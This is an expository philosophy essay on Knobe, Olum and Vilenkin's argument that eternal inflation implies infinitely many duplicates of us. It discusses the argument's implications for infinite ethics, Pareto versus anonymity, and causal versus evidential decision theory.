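# Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin on infinitely many duplicates: "Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology"

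## Why would there be infinitely many copies of us?

The philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin drafted *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* in 2003, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published it in 2006. Its thesis is that space is infinite and that every course of events that physics allows takes place in infinitely many parts of it. If so, there are infinitely many planets exactly like Earth, each with a person exactly like you on it, and infinitely many others where things went differently in every way they could have. Knobe and his colleagues liken this to a claim by the ancient Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus, whose argument is lost, that whatever can happen either is happening now or will happen later. Their own argument rests on cosmology and quantum mechanics, and most of the physics comes from an earlier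 paper by Vilenkin and the physicist Jaume Garriga, *Many worlds in one* (2001). Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin then drew consequences for ethics and for estimates of how long civilisations last.

### Inflation and island universes

Cosmic inflation is a burst of extremely fast, accelerating expansion in the very early universe. The physicist Alan Guth proposed it in 1981 to explain why distant parts of the sky look so alike and why space is so nearly flat. In the version Knobe and colleagues describe, a state of matter called the false vacuum drives the expansion. It has a very high energy density, and its gravity repels instead of attracting. It is also unstable and eventually decays into ordinary vacuum. This decay, which is the big bang for anyone who later lives there, ends the fast expansion and turns the false vacuum's energy into hot matter and radiation.

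The decay happens by chance and not everywhere at once, and the part that has not yet decayed keeps growing. The philosopher of science John Norton (2018) writes in *Eternal Inflation* that in one Hubble time, a natural unit of time, lengths grow by a factor of about 2.7 and volumes by a factor of about 20. So unless more than 95 per cent of the inflating volume decays in each Hubble time, more of it is left at the end than at the start. This is why most physicists who work on the subject expect inflation, once begun, never to end everywhere. They call this eternal inflation.

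Chris Smeenk (2013) explains a second mechanism in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*. The field behind inflation may roll slowly down an energy slope while quantum fluctuations push it about at random. Inflation continues where the fluctuations push the field uphill faster than it rolls down.

A region where inflation has ended is an island universe, and we live in one. Seen from outside, an island starts small and grows without limit, because the false vacuum along its edge keeps decaying, but its size is finite at every moment. The inhabitants measure time from the big bang, which for them is the local decay of the false vacuum. Their "now" includes every place where the same amount of time has passed since that decay, even places that have yet to decay by the outside clock. The endless future growth seen from outside is therefore, for the inhabitants, infinite space that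 exists all at once. Both descriptions are correct, because relativity has no preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments. An island that is infinite inside can therefore form from a finite patch, in a universe that may itself be finite at each moment of the outside clock, and one such island is enough for the argument about duplicates.

### Finitely many histories

In the paper, a history is a specification of what a finite region of space contains at successive moments over a finite time. Classical physics allows infinitely many histories, since a particle's position can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, but quantum mechanics limits how much detail a history can have.

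The paper's example is a radioactive atom that decays either before or after noon. The decay leaves traces in the surroundings, and each alternative has its own probability. But if we divide the day into shorter and shorter intervals and ask in which one the atom decayed, the alternatives eventually interfere with one another, and we can't assign them consistent probabilities. Alternatives that do not interfere have "decohered", and only those count as distinct histories. So beyond some level of detail, a finer description yields no further histories.

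Garriga and Vilenkin estimated an upper limit on the number of possible histories of the part of the universe we can observe, from recombination, when the universe first became transparent, to the present. They divided this region of spacetime into cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history is a choice of bin for each cell, so the logarithm of the number of histories is the number of cells times the logarithm of the number of bins. The uncertainty principle limits the number of useful bins. This limit rises only in proportion to the width of a cell, while the number of cells falls with the fourth power of that width, so the finest grid allows the most histories. The region's spacetime volume is about 10²⁴⁴ in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity, and the logarithm of the number of histories is therefore at most about 10²⁴⁴.

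That figure is far too high, as Garriga and Vilenkin point out, because decoherence fails long before cells get so small. An atom is about 10²⁵ Planck lengths across, so a grid of atom-sized cells has 10¹⁰⁰ times fewer cells, which brings their number below 10¹⁵⁰. Knobe and colleagues therefore quote 10 raised to the power 10¹⁵⁰ as the number of possible histories of the observable universe.

A second argument uses entropy instead of cells and bins. Several physicists have argued that the entropy of a finite region has a finite upper limit. In the best-known proposal, the area of the region's boundary determines that limit. Limiting the entropy also limits how many states of the region can be fully distinguished from one another. With finitely many such states and finitely many time steps, the number of coarse-grained histories is finite too. The area formula fails in some cases, such as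 matter collapsing inside a black hole, but Garriga and Vilenkin need only some finite bound.

They also mention a simpler argument, which is enough for much of the philosophy. If minds work by discrete steps, such as neurons firing or not firing, then only finitely many sequences of mental operations can occur in a finite region in a finite time. The number of different lives people could experience there would therefore be finite, even if the number of possible physical histories were infinite.

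### From infinite space to duplicates

An infinite island contains infinitely many non-overlapping regions the size of our observable universe. Since these regions can have only finitely many different histories, at least one history must occur infinitely often. This does not show that ours does, because every other region might be lifeless.

Quantum mechanics gives a nonzero probability to everything that is not forbidden by an exact conservation law, such as conservation of energy or electric charge. Let p be the probability that a given region has a history exactly like ours up to now. If the regions are independent, the chance that none of n other regions has this history is (1 − p)ⁿ. However small p is, this chance goes to zero as n grows. When n is 1/p, it is about 37 per cent; with ten times as many regions, it is about 1 in 20,000. Since there are infinitely many regions, the history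 occurs in at least one other region with probability 1. The same calculation applies to the infinitely many regions beyond that one, so with probability 1 the history occurs infinitely many times.

"With probability 1" is a little weaker than "necessarily". An endless run of fair coin tosses could in principle come up heads every time, but the probability of that is zero.

The calculation requires that the regions be independent and that p not shrink towards zero from one region to the next. Garriga and Vilenkin expect regions to be independent if they are far enough apart, though neighbouring ones share some large-scale features of the microwave sky. To support the condition on p, they can point to recombination, when every region was nearly featureless and differed from the others only by tiny ripples, presumably of quantum origin.

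By the same reasoning, infinitely many regions share our history up to this moment, and each contains a duplicate of you. Their histories then diverge, and every possible continuation occurs in infinitely many regions.

### Frequency

If everything happens infinitely often, it is no longer obvious what "rare" means. There are infinitely many planets with life and infinitely many without, and dividing one infinity by the other gives no answer. Knobe and colleagues therefore define frequency as a limit. The frequency of life is the value that the share of planets with life inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows without bound. The sphere's location must be chosen without regard to the thing being counted.

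They then use the law of large numbers to equate frequency with quantum probability. If an outcome has probability x in each of many independent regions, the share of regions in which it occurs approaches x as the number of regions grows. Infinitely many planets were in exactly the state Earth was in 300 million years ago. Some share of them went on to have mammals, a smaller share had humans, and an extremely small share had you. Each share equals the probability of that outcome given the earlier state.

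### How the claim differs from its relatives

The idea that an infinite universe repeats itself is older than eternal inflation. George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit argued in "Life in the Infinite Universe" (1979) that an infinite and roughly uniform universe should contain regions whose histories closely resemble ours. They assumed that space is infinite, whereas Garriga and Vilenkin derive this from inflation. They also used classical physics, in which histories form a continuum. Any one exact history may then have probability zero, in which case the argument that it must recur fails. The finite count of histories allows the stronger conclusion that some regions have histories identical to ours.

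Modal realism, the philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist and are as real as ours, also implies that every possible history happens somewhere. But Lewis's worlds have no spatial, temporal or causal connection with one another, whereas the regions in the inflationary argument are all parts of the actual world, lie at enormous but ordinary distances, and share a causal origin. We can therefore have evidence about them indirectly, by testing a physical theory here and working out what it implies elsewhere.

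The inflationary argument is separate from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe branches whenever a measurement has several possible outcomes, and is neutral about whether that interpretation is true. If it is, each branch contains its own inflating universe with infinitely many regions. Garriga and Vilenkin call the distant regions "unquestionably real", unlike the branches. That is too strong. The regions are real if space is infinite, but that is itself an inference. In *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, the physicist Oliver Janssen (2026) says that the wider picture, in which many island universes differ in their physical constants, is a hypothesis that no experiment has verified.

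### Objections

Garriga and Vilenkin concede that their argument is "far from being a rigorous proof", though they think it makes the conclusion plausible. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, give four main reasons for holding that repetition does not follow from current physics.

One objection is that the infinity of space is an assumption. This describes Ellis and Brundrit's argument better than Garriga and Vilenkin's, which derives infinite space from eternal inflation. The objection still has force, though, because the derivation makes their conclusion only as secure as eternal inflation. Their argument also assumes that distant parts of the island universe began much as our part did. Inflation gives some reason to expect this, since one process made the whole island, but nobody can observe those parts to check.

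Soler Gil and Alfonseca's complaint about quantum theory is weaker. They object that the count relies on the decoherent-histories approach, which many specialists do not accept, and on space being made of discrete units, for which there is no evidence. The second objection is a misreading, because the cells are a way of describing a region, and the uncertainty principle limits how fine they can usefully be whether or not space itself is discrete. In reply to the first, the entropy bound gives a finite count without cells and bins, but the bound is itself a conjecture, and Garriga and Vilenkin still state the result in terms of coarse-grained histories.

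Gravity is a more serious problem because it allows energy density to rise without limit, as in a collapsing star, so there is no obvious ceiling on the number of bins. Garriga and Vilenkin put everything above the Planck density into a single bin. Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that every history passed through such a state at the big bang, and that the Earth orbits a black hole at the centre of the galaxy. But the histories being counted begin at recombination, long after the extreme densities had gone, and a black hole's pull on the stars around it is recorded in cells outside it, where all the values are moderate. The single bin does make "identical" somewhat less strict, because two matching regions might still differ in places so dense that no observer could tell.

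The last objection is that an expanding universe may keep creating new possibilities, so that histories never repeat. This would matter if the claim were about histories of unlimited length. But over any finite period, such as the time from recombination to now or a human lifetime, the number of possible histories is finite and the recurrence argument holds.

Another difficulty is defining frequencies in an infinite collection. Guth illustrated it with whole numbers, and Norton repeats the example. If the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are odd. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the share of odd ones tends to two thirds. Such limits depend on the order of counting, and in eternal inflation there are many possible orders and no agreement on which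 is right. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. Smeenk describes an absurd result of one natural-looking rule, which counts everything up to a given time and then lets that time increase. Under this rule, observers in a universe 13 billion years old vastly outnumber those in one 13.7 billion years old, only because new island universes form at a rapidly increasing rate.

The measure problem does not affect the claim that infinitely many duplicates exist, because that claim does not depend on the order in which anyone counts them. Frequencies inside a single island are also fairly safe, since growing spheres follow actual distances in a space that is uniform on large scales, and the limit is the same wherever the sphere is centred. The problem arises in comparisons between islands, especially islands with different physics. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) similarly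 observes that the measure problem is less severe when all regions end up in the same vacuum. Knobe and colleagues avoid the worst of the problem by confining themselves to one island.

Norton separates two things that are both called probability. In an infinite array of fair coins, one of them ours, physics gives each coin an even chance of heads. But nothing in the physics of coins justifies treating ours as a random draw from the whole array. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin need only the physical chance to equate frequency with quantum probability, but their later argument about doomsday needs the random draw, so it is still open to Norton's objection.

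### Where inflation and infinite space stand

Inflation is still the leading account of the early universe. Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Inflation in a nutshell*, list near-flat space and the nearly equal strength of early density ripples on all scales among its confirmed predictions. Searches for the gravitational waves that inflation can produce have found none so far, which rules out some of the simplest models. Recent combinations of data are in tension with the long-favoured Starobinsky model, although *Reheating matters* (2026) traces the tension to galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), since measurements of the microwave background agree with the model without them. Disputes like this are about which version of inflation is right.

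Physicists are less united on inflation than textbooks suggest. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,675 respondents to an open online poll, a slim majority of whom chose inflation as the best explanation of the early universe's puzzles. In the smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), taken at a specialist conference, 34 of 77 (44 per cent) chose it.

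Support for inflation only partly extends to eternal inflation. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still treats endless self-reproduction as a generic prediction of inflation, and counts it as a defect because of the measure problem, which Janssen also describes as unsolved. But Smeenk noted in 2013 that nobody had made "generic" precise, and that the calculations apply known physics in conditions where it may not hold. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) challenges the random-kicks mechanism itself. It argues that the standard derivation mistakes quantum uncertainty for real, random jumps of the field, and that without something that acts as a measurement, there are no jumps to keep inflation going. In theories where quantum states collapse spontaneously, however, the jumps are real, and eternal inflation becomes possible again.

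We can measure the shape of space to some extent. If space is uniform throughout and connected in the simplest way, then flat or "open" (negatively curved) space is infinite, while "closed" (positively curved) space is finite, like the surface of a sphere. Recent results are mixed. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, combined supernovae with DESI data and found a mild preference for open space, about two standard deviations from flat. The preference weakened when they left out the nearer supernovae, and in one of three samples it switched to closed space. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) also favours open space when microwave background data are included, at 2.4 standard deviations from flat, but at under 2 with a different analysis of those data. Earlier data from the Planck satellite, taken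 alone, had favoured closed space at more than three standard deviations. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews the main surveys and finds most of them compatible with flatness.

An open universe would fit one form of the theory, in which an island that forms by quantum tunnelling out of the false vacuum is open and infinite inside. But the curvature parameter that Turner and colleagues favour, between 0.2 and 0.3, is far larger than a long period of inflation should leave behind. A measurement of perfect flatness would not show whether the universe is infinite, because inflation could have stretched a closed, finite universe until the part we can observe looked flat.

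## Do our choices still matter if every choice is made somewhere?

Knobe and colleagues compare their theory with Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence, on which everything that happens will happen again, in the same order, infinitely many times. Their example is a novelist deciding whether to keep working on his book this evening or relax in front of a sitcom. Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche meant eternal recurrence as a claim about the universe or as a way of thinking about one's life. On either reading, the idea makes the novelist's choice serious. Before he turns on the television, he should ask whether he would be willing to have that evening repeat for all eternity, a thought Nietzsche called "the greatest weight".

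Duplicates, by contrast, make it seem that nothing depends on the novelist's choice. Whatever he does tonight, infinitely many people exactly like him will finish the book and infinitely many others will abandon it. His choice does not cause theirs, and the paper assumes causal decision theory, so he should consider only what his own act causes.

The novelist does still have a choice. Knobe and colleagues contrast their theory with what they call actualism, a strong determinism on which nothing could happen except what does happen, so each region has only one possible history. Inflation leaves many histories possible in each region and makes every one of them actual in some region or other. The novelist could therefore go either way, but it is still unclear whether he has any reason to care which way he goes.

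### What duplicates change depends on what you care about

Someone who wants to go jogging has a de se concern, meaning that she wants to go jogging herself and would not be satisfied if only other people of her type did. Infinitely many of her duplicates will jog and infinitely many will stay at home, but none of them is her, so they don't weaken her reason to go.

Much the same is true of love for particular people. A father sees his daughter crying and runs to comfort her. Infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying for the same reason, and he can help only one of them. But she is the one he loves, and the others give him no reason to find his action less important.

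Both replies assume that a duplicate, however similar, is a different person. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* that most philosophers of personal identity accept this. If someone built a perfect copy of you on a distant planet while you were still here, the copy would not be you. Much of our ordinary motivation concerns ourselves and people we know, so the existence of duplicates leaves most of it unchanged.

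Values that depend on uniqueness are more vulnerable. An art collector may value a painting because there is nothing like it in the whole world, a scientist may be proud of being the only person ever to have had some insight, and an environmentalist may want to protect the last herd of a species. Taken literally, all three beliefs are false, because there are infinitely many such paintings, insights and herds. Knobe and colleagues ask whether people care about literal uniqueness, or whether it would be enough for the painting to be the only one within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs (a parsec is about three light years), which would probably satisfy most collectors.

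If a nuclear war or an asteroid destroyed our civilisation, infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours would carry on. Those who fear such a disaster because they love the people and institutions around them still have just as much reason to fear it, but anyone who fears that it would leave the universe with nothing even remotely like humanity is mistaken. Most of us probably have both fears, and Knobe and colleagues do not try to say how our overall concern should change.

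### Infinite totals

A donor gives money to the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, to increase the number of goldfinches. Someone who accepts the total happiness principle wants to increase the total amount of happiness. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches and an infinite amount of happiness, neither can succeed. Suppose that infinitely many people have one unit of happiness each, and you give one of them a second unit. The list of happiness levels changes from 1, 1, 1, 1, … to 2, 1, 1, 1, …, but both lists add up to the same infinity, and the total would still be the same if you had helped a million people.

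The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls the general problem "infinitarian paralysis". If a world contains both infinite good and infinite suffering, its net total is undefined. Theories that judge acts by their effect on the total then imply that it makes no ethical difference whether we cause another holocaust or prevent one. Bostrom thinks this implication refutes any theory that has it. Switching to averages does not help, because a finite change cannot shift the average of an infinite population. Doubting the cosmology does not help either, since even a small probability of an infinite world makes the expected total of every act infinite or undefined. The problem also affects non-consequentialist views that give some weight to overall well-being alongside rights and special obligations.

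The 2003 draft left open how much people must revise their views. They must revise them radically if they really care about the total amount of happiness, but if they care about causing more happiness than they prevent, they need only "a few technical changes" in how they describe their view. The published version makes those changes using a method that the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997.

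Their method is to compare worlds over larger and larger finite parts. It applies to two worlds with the same locations, meaning the people or places where value occurs. In the simplest version, which Bostrom restates, world A is better than world B if we can expand any finite set of locations into a larger finite set on which A has more value, and A stays ahead however many more locations we add. In the happiness example, we can expand any finite group of people to include the person you helped. The world in which you helped her is then exactly one unit ahead, however many more people we add, so it is better even though its total is no larger. By the same reasoning, a world with an extra goldfinch has more goldfinches in the sense that matters to the donor.

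This simple rule cannot rank two worlds when each is better in infinitely many places. Bostrom's example is an immortal person whose daily well-being runs either 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The second life is better on every odd day, so we can always put it ahead by adding enough odd days to the set. Vallentyne and Kagan's stronger rule applies where locations have a natural order, as days do, and compares only unbroken stretches. The first life then ranks higher because it averages 2.5 a day, while the second averages 2. But people have no natural order, and many utilitarians would deny that it matters where in space or time a happy person lives. The total happiness principle does not need the stronger rule as long as each act affects only finitely many people.

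Another option is to change the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Infinite* adds up value with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite sizes. A hyperreal total can be written as a sequence of running totals. Without your help these are 1, 2, 3, 4, …, and with it they are 2, 3, 4, 5, …, so you increase the total by exactly one. But the running totals depend on the order in which we count people. If two sequences keep overtaking each other, we must also choose which infinite sets of positions count as "almost all" of them, and nothing seems to favour one choice over another.

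David Lewis faced a similar worry about his modal realism, since all the good and evil in all the possible worlds exists whatever we do. He accepted that this was a problem for anyone who wants to improve the total across all worlds, and favoured an ethics concerned with our own. The problem is easier in an inflationary universe. No act changes anything in the collection of all possible worlds, because that collection could not have been different, but an act in an inflationary universe does change what happens at one place in the actual world. It leaves distant places as they were, and the local difference is of the kind that counts under Vallentyne and Kagan's rule.

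### Do we only choose which history we are in?

Jonathan Knutzen argues in *Every History* that we still make no difference to the world as a whole. Suppose that Ayumi needs help and you can easily give it. Infinitely many duplicates of you face the same choice about duplicates of Ayumi, and, say, two thirds of them help. The laws of physics fix that share, so your decision does not change it. Your decision also does not change which histories occur, since every possible history occurs anyway. Knutzen concludes that our choices are "self-locating rather than world-determining". By helping Ayumi, you find yourself in one of the histories where she gets help, but the universe contains the same pattern of good and bad either way.

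Knutzen infers that ethics needs a local point of view, not that you may as well leave Ayumi alone. An instruction to make the world better has to mean better "around here", where "here" may include everything we could ever affect. He thinks the size of the universe is a problem for impersonal consequentialism, which judges acts by their results from no particular place. From that standpoint, he says, it is hard to see why we should care whether our own branch of humanity dies out early in the 22nd century or late in the 567th. Other views do not have this problem. For example, if you owe Ayumi help because of the respect due to a person, the size of the universe is irrelevant.

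Knutzen is right about the pattern, but it doesn't follow that helping makes the world no better. We can write 1 for each Ayumi who gets help and 0 for each who doesn't. If you help, the list might be 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. If you don't, it is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. Both lists contain infinitely many ones and zeros, and in both the share of ones tends to two thirds. But if you help, one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

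Two attractive principles conflict here. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better. According to the other, usually called anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at every level of well-being, whoever those people are. In a finite world the two principles never conflict, because helping someone always changes the numbers. But in an infinite world we can turn the second list into the first just by rearranging who gets help, so the lists are equally good by anonymity, but the first is better by Pareto. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinite time*, gives a similar pair of sequences and concludes that theories which add up value cannot satisfy both principles.

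Knutzen's conclusion therefore depends on anonymity for infinite populations, and there is a good argument against anonymity in that case. In *Infinite Utilitarianism*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) discuss a soccer team with infinitely many positions, filled by players whose talent levels are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. A trainer raises the level at every position by one, which leaves the list of levels the same as before. The mathematician Joel Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero had concluded from such cases that the team is no better.

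Lauwers and Vallentyne reply by starting from a team of beginners, all at level zero. Raising one position by a unit improves this team, since its total goes from zero to one, and raising all the other positions as well cannot make it worse. So raising every position by one improves the beginners. They then assume that whether a change is an improvement depends only on how much it adds or removes at each position, not on the starting levels. If so, the same training improves the original team, even though the pattern is unchanged. Hamkins and Montero could reject that assumption, but this is hard for anyone who adds up value in the finite case, where an extra unit counts the same whatever the starting level.

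Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, report that nearly all proposals for adding up value in infinite worlds keep Pareto and give up unrestricted anonymity. These proposals can keep a weaker form of anonymity, on which swapping the fortunes of finitely many people makes no difference. This seems to be as much impartiality as the utilitarian needs, since your Ayumi still counts for as much as any other. Tarsney and Wilkinson compare two outcomes by adding up the differences in value at each location. The difference is one for Ayumi and zero everywhere else, so we can ignore the parts of the universe we don't affect.

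Knutzen grants that a rule like this may give the right verdict, but he asks why anyone who attaches no special importance to our location should care how things go in it. The reason to help Ayumi, however, is that her life will go better and nobody's will go worse, which has nothing to do with our location. Describing the choice as self-locating, as if you were picking which of several finished regions to live in, is also misleading, because this Ayumi would have gone without help if you had refused. We really cannot change frequencies, so someone whose only aim is to raise the share of people in the universe who flourish has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

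Pareto's verdict can depend on whether the locations are people or times. Suppose that in one world infinitely many immortals all begin in misery, and each day one more becomes happy for good. In a second world they all begin happy, and each day one more becomes miserable for good. Every person is better off in the first world, but on every day the second has infinitely many happy people and the first has only finitely many. Tarsney and Wilkinson list this conflict between the two versions of Pareto among several impossibility results for infinite ethics. Another is that no one can explicitly write down a complete ranking of infinite worlds that respects both Pareto and the weaker form of anonymity. Helping Ayumi avoids these problems as long as the help affects only finitely many people and times.

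### What if every act has endless effects?

That condition may be false. Schwitzgebel first argued against it in a blog post, *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), and then at length with Jacob Barandes, a physicist and philosopher, in a chapter of Schwitzgebel's *The Weirdness of the World*. If you raise your hand, light bounces off it differently, and some of that light escapes into space. Eventually a photon hits a star or a speck of dust, which then behaves slightly differently and disturbs other things. If the universe lasts forever, particles will keep moving long after the stars have burned out, and they will occasionally form new galaxies by chance. Given endless time, the disturbance from your hand will cause infinitely many deaths and prevent infinitely many others. It will also reach one of these new galaxies and push a telescope's detector over its threshold,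 so that an astronomer wins a prize she would otherwise have missed.

In that case every act changes infinitely many locations, some for the better and some for the worse. Vallentyne and Kagan's simple rule then cannot rank two acts, because we can put either one ahead by adding the right locations to the comparison. Schwitzgebel compares giving money to charity with using it to burn down a neighbour's house. Each act has infinite good and bad effects, so neither has a definable total. Even a 0.01 per cent credence in this cosmology spoils the calculation. He advises us to stop evaluating acts by their consequences over the whole life of the cosmos, either by giving distant effects less weight or by leaving them out, though he admits that no way of doing so is entirely elegant.

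Tarsney and Wilkinson have a less arbitrary reason for setting such effects aside. Their second rule compares probabilities instead of outcomes. For each location, it multiplies each amount of value that might occur there by the difference your choice makes to the probability of that amount, then adds up the results. Giving to charity may well change which creatures arise in the distant future. But we have no evidence that it makes any particular creature more likely than arson would, so those terms are all zero and only the foreseeable effects remain. Similarly, if one act gives a distant person a benefit on heads and another gives her the same benefit on tails, your choice may determine whether she gets it, but her chances are equal either way.

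Schwitzgebel considers treating the distant effects as equal in expectation and subtracting them from both sides, but he rejects this because subtracting one infinite series from another leads to paradoxes. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule avoids this objection because it takes the difference at each location first, so the sum has only finitely many nonzero terms and is the same in any order. But the rule ranks the acts by what we can foresee, and if their effects really are endless, there may be no fact about which act actually leads to the better world.

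The physics is also uncertain. Only some versions of the standard cosmological model imply that new galaxies and minds will keep forming by chance. Tarsney and Wilkinson think there is much less support for the claim that our own future contains an infinite amount of value than for the claim that the universe as a whole does.

Tarsney and Wilkinson are more worried about infinite effects that we could predict. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. By making humanity's survival more likely, we would raise the probability that infinitely many people exist. If all their lives would be good, the rule favours survival. But suppose that infinitely many of the lives would be good and infinitely many bad, and that we can raise the probability of this population from 50 to 51 per cent. The rule doesn't settle whether we should,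 and it isn't clear what the right answer is. Tarsney and Wilkinson leave such cases unsolved. Their chapter appeared in a 2025 collection and has drawn at least one reply, *Eternal Futures and Finite Agency*, which objects to its assumptions about time. That dispute does not affect the basic problem of duplicates, which requires only that space be infinite.

### Does repetition make a life worth less?

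All these repairs assume that each copy of a good thing counts. If a second copy added nothing, there would be no point in helping Ayumi, because infinitely many people are already living the same life she would have with your help.

Schwitzgebel defends the value of repetition with a story about a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, enjoying the same reeds and stones each time as if they were new. If you told it that it had done all this before, it would still want to go round again, and you would harm it by stopping it. Schwitzgebel concludes that repeating good things makes the cosmos better. Later rounds may be worth less than the first, but as long as their value does not shrink towards zero, endless repetition has infinite value.

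The story does not quite support this, because the goldfish is one continuing animal that loses something if you stop it, whereas a duplicate who never comes into existence loses nothing. The story therefore leaves open whether a universe with more duplicates is better than one with fewer. But it does show that a good experience is just as good for whoever has it, even if the same experience has occurred before. That is enough reason to help Ayumi, who already exists and whose life will go worse if you do not.

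## Should you choose as if for all your duplicates?

The novelist cannot affect what his distant duplicates do tonight, but his own choice may be evidence about theirs. In a footnote, Knobe and colleagues grant that most of his duplicates will very probably choose as he does, so by working he maximises the expected frequency with which his duplicates work. They still assume that it would be a mistake for him to aim at this. They acknowledge that this is a complex problem in decision theory, but they do not argue for causal decision theory, which the paper presupposes.

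### Two theories of choice

In both causal and evidential decision theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by a probability, add up the results and choose the act with the highest sum. Causal decision theory uses the probability that your act would bring the outcome about, while evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given that you perform the act. Evidential decision theory therefore also counts your act as evidence about things it does not affect.

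Causal and evidential decision theory disagree in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you can take $5 or send the other $20. You cannot communicate, and each of you cares only about your own money. Causal decision theory tells you to take the $5, because you cannot influence the copy, and taking leaves you $5 richer than sending whatever the copy does. But the copy thinks exactly as you do, so it will almost certainly make the same choice. Evidential decision theory therefore tells you to send, since you can expect to get $20 if you send and only $5 if you take.

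Philosophers are divided between causal and evidential decision theory. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which the two theories also disagree. About 30 per cent of the philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20 per cent the evidential one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards the causal answer.

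One reason is a family of medical examples. Suppose a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that you have the gene, but it is obviously sensible. Oesterheld replies that if you decide by thinking about the medical evidence, your choice reflects that thinking and not a craving, so it reveals little about your genes. This reply does not apply to the case of the copy, because you and your copy share the thinking itself.

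Giving up causal decision theory would not by itself change what the novelist should do with his evening. Under evidential decision theory, he should choose whatever would be the best news by his own standards. If he only wants to finish his own book, it makes no difference to him whether distant duplicates finish theirs. Their choices matter to him only if he cares about what happens far away, as a believer in the total happiness principle does, or if he stands to gain from what they do, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

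### How much does one choice reveal?

The proportion of the novelist's duplicates who work equals the physical probability, p, that someone in exactly his state will work. If he knows that p is 70 per cent, then he knows that 70 per cent of his duplicates work whatever he does. He learns nothing new about them from his own choice, just as you learn nothing about a coin from one more toss if you already know its bias.

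Now suppose he considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. His expected value for p is 1/2. If he chooses to work, he should give more weight to high values, because they made that choice more likely. By Bayes's rule the probability density, which was 1 everywhere, becomes 2p. The new expected value is the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. A majority of his duplicates work if p is above 1/2, and the probability of that is now 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. If he watches television instead, the expected value is 1/3 and the probability that a majority work is 1/4.

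His choice therefore makes a difference of 1/3 to the frequency he should expect. In general, if his beliefs about p have mean m and variance v, the difference is v / (m(1 − m)), so it shrinks as he becomes more certain. Suppose he starts with no idea about p and then recalls 18 similar evenings, nine spent working and nine watching television. If the same p applied on all of them, one more choice makes a difference of only 1/21, or about 5 percentage points.

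Ignorance of p alone gives only a three-in-four chance that most duplicates will choose as the novelist does, so the footnote's claim that they very probably will needs a further assumption. It would be true if brains were almost deterministic over an evening, so that p was close to 0 or 1 and the novelist did not know which. If p is equally likely to be 1 or 99 per cent, choosing to work raises the expected share of duplicates who work from 50 to about 98 per cent. Whether real choices are like this depends on how easily quantum events can change a decision.

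This simple model treats the novelist's choice as if he were watching a stranger choose, but his duplicates are going through the same deliberation. If he thinks of a good reason to work, so do nearly all of them, and by the time he acts he may already know most of what he could learn from acting. But if he is still working out what his reasons support, everyone who reasons in the same way will reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld calls this a logical connection, since two runs of one procedure on the same inputs must give the same answer.

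A game that Oesterheld adapts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter shows how strong the connection must be. Each of 20 people can either take $5 or give $2 to each of the other 19. If everyone takes, each gets $5, and if everyone gives, each gets $38. Let d be the amount by which your giving raises the probability that any other player gives. Under evidential decision theory, you should give if 38d is more than 5, so d must be above about 13 per cent. A difference of 1/3 would be enough, but 1/21 would not. With a million players, d would only need to be above about 2.5 in a million.

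Your choice can stop being useful evidence about the other players' choices once you have other information about them. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly and tells you that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. You then learn almost nothing more from your own choice, so you have no evidential reason to give. Experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found something similar in prisoner's dilemmas. People refused to cooperate 97 per cent of the time when told that the other player had refused, and 84 per cent when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when told nothing. This would make sense if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, though it is usually explained as irrationality. When Hofstadter ran a version of the game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them defected.

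### Cooperation with distant strangers

We know almost nothing about the people in distant regions, and there may be infinitely many of them. Oesterheld argues that evidential reasoning therefore matters far more across the universe than on Earth. The resulting proposal is called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

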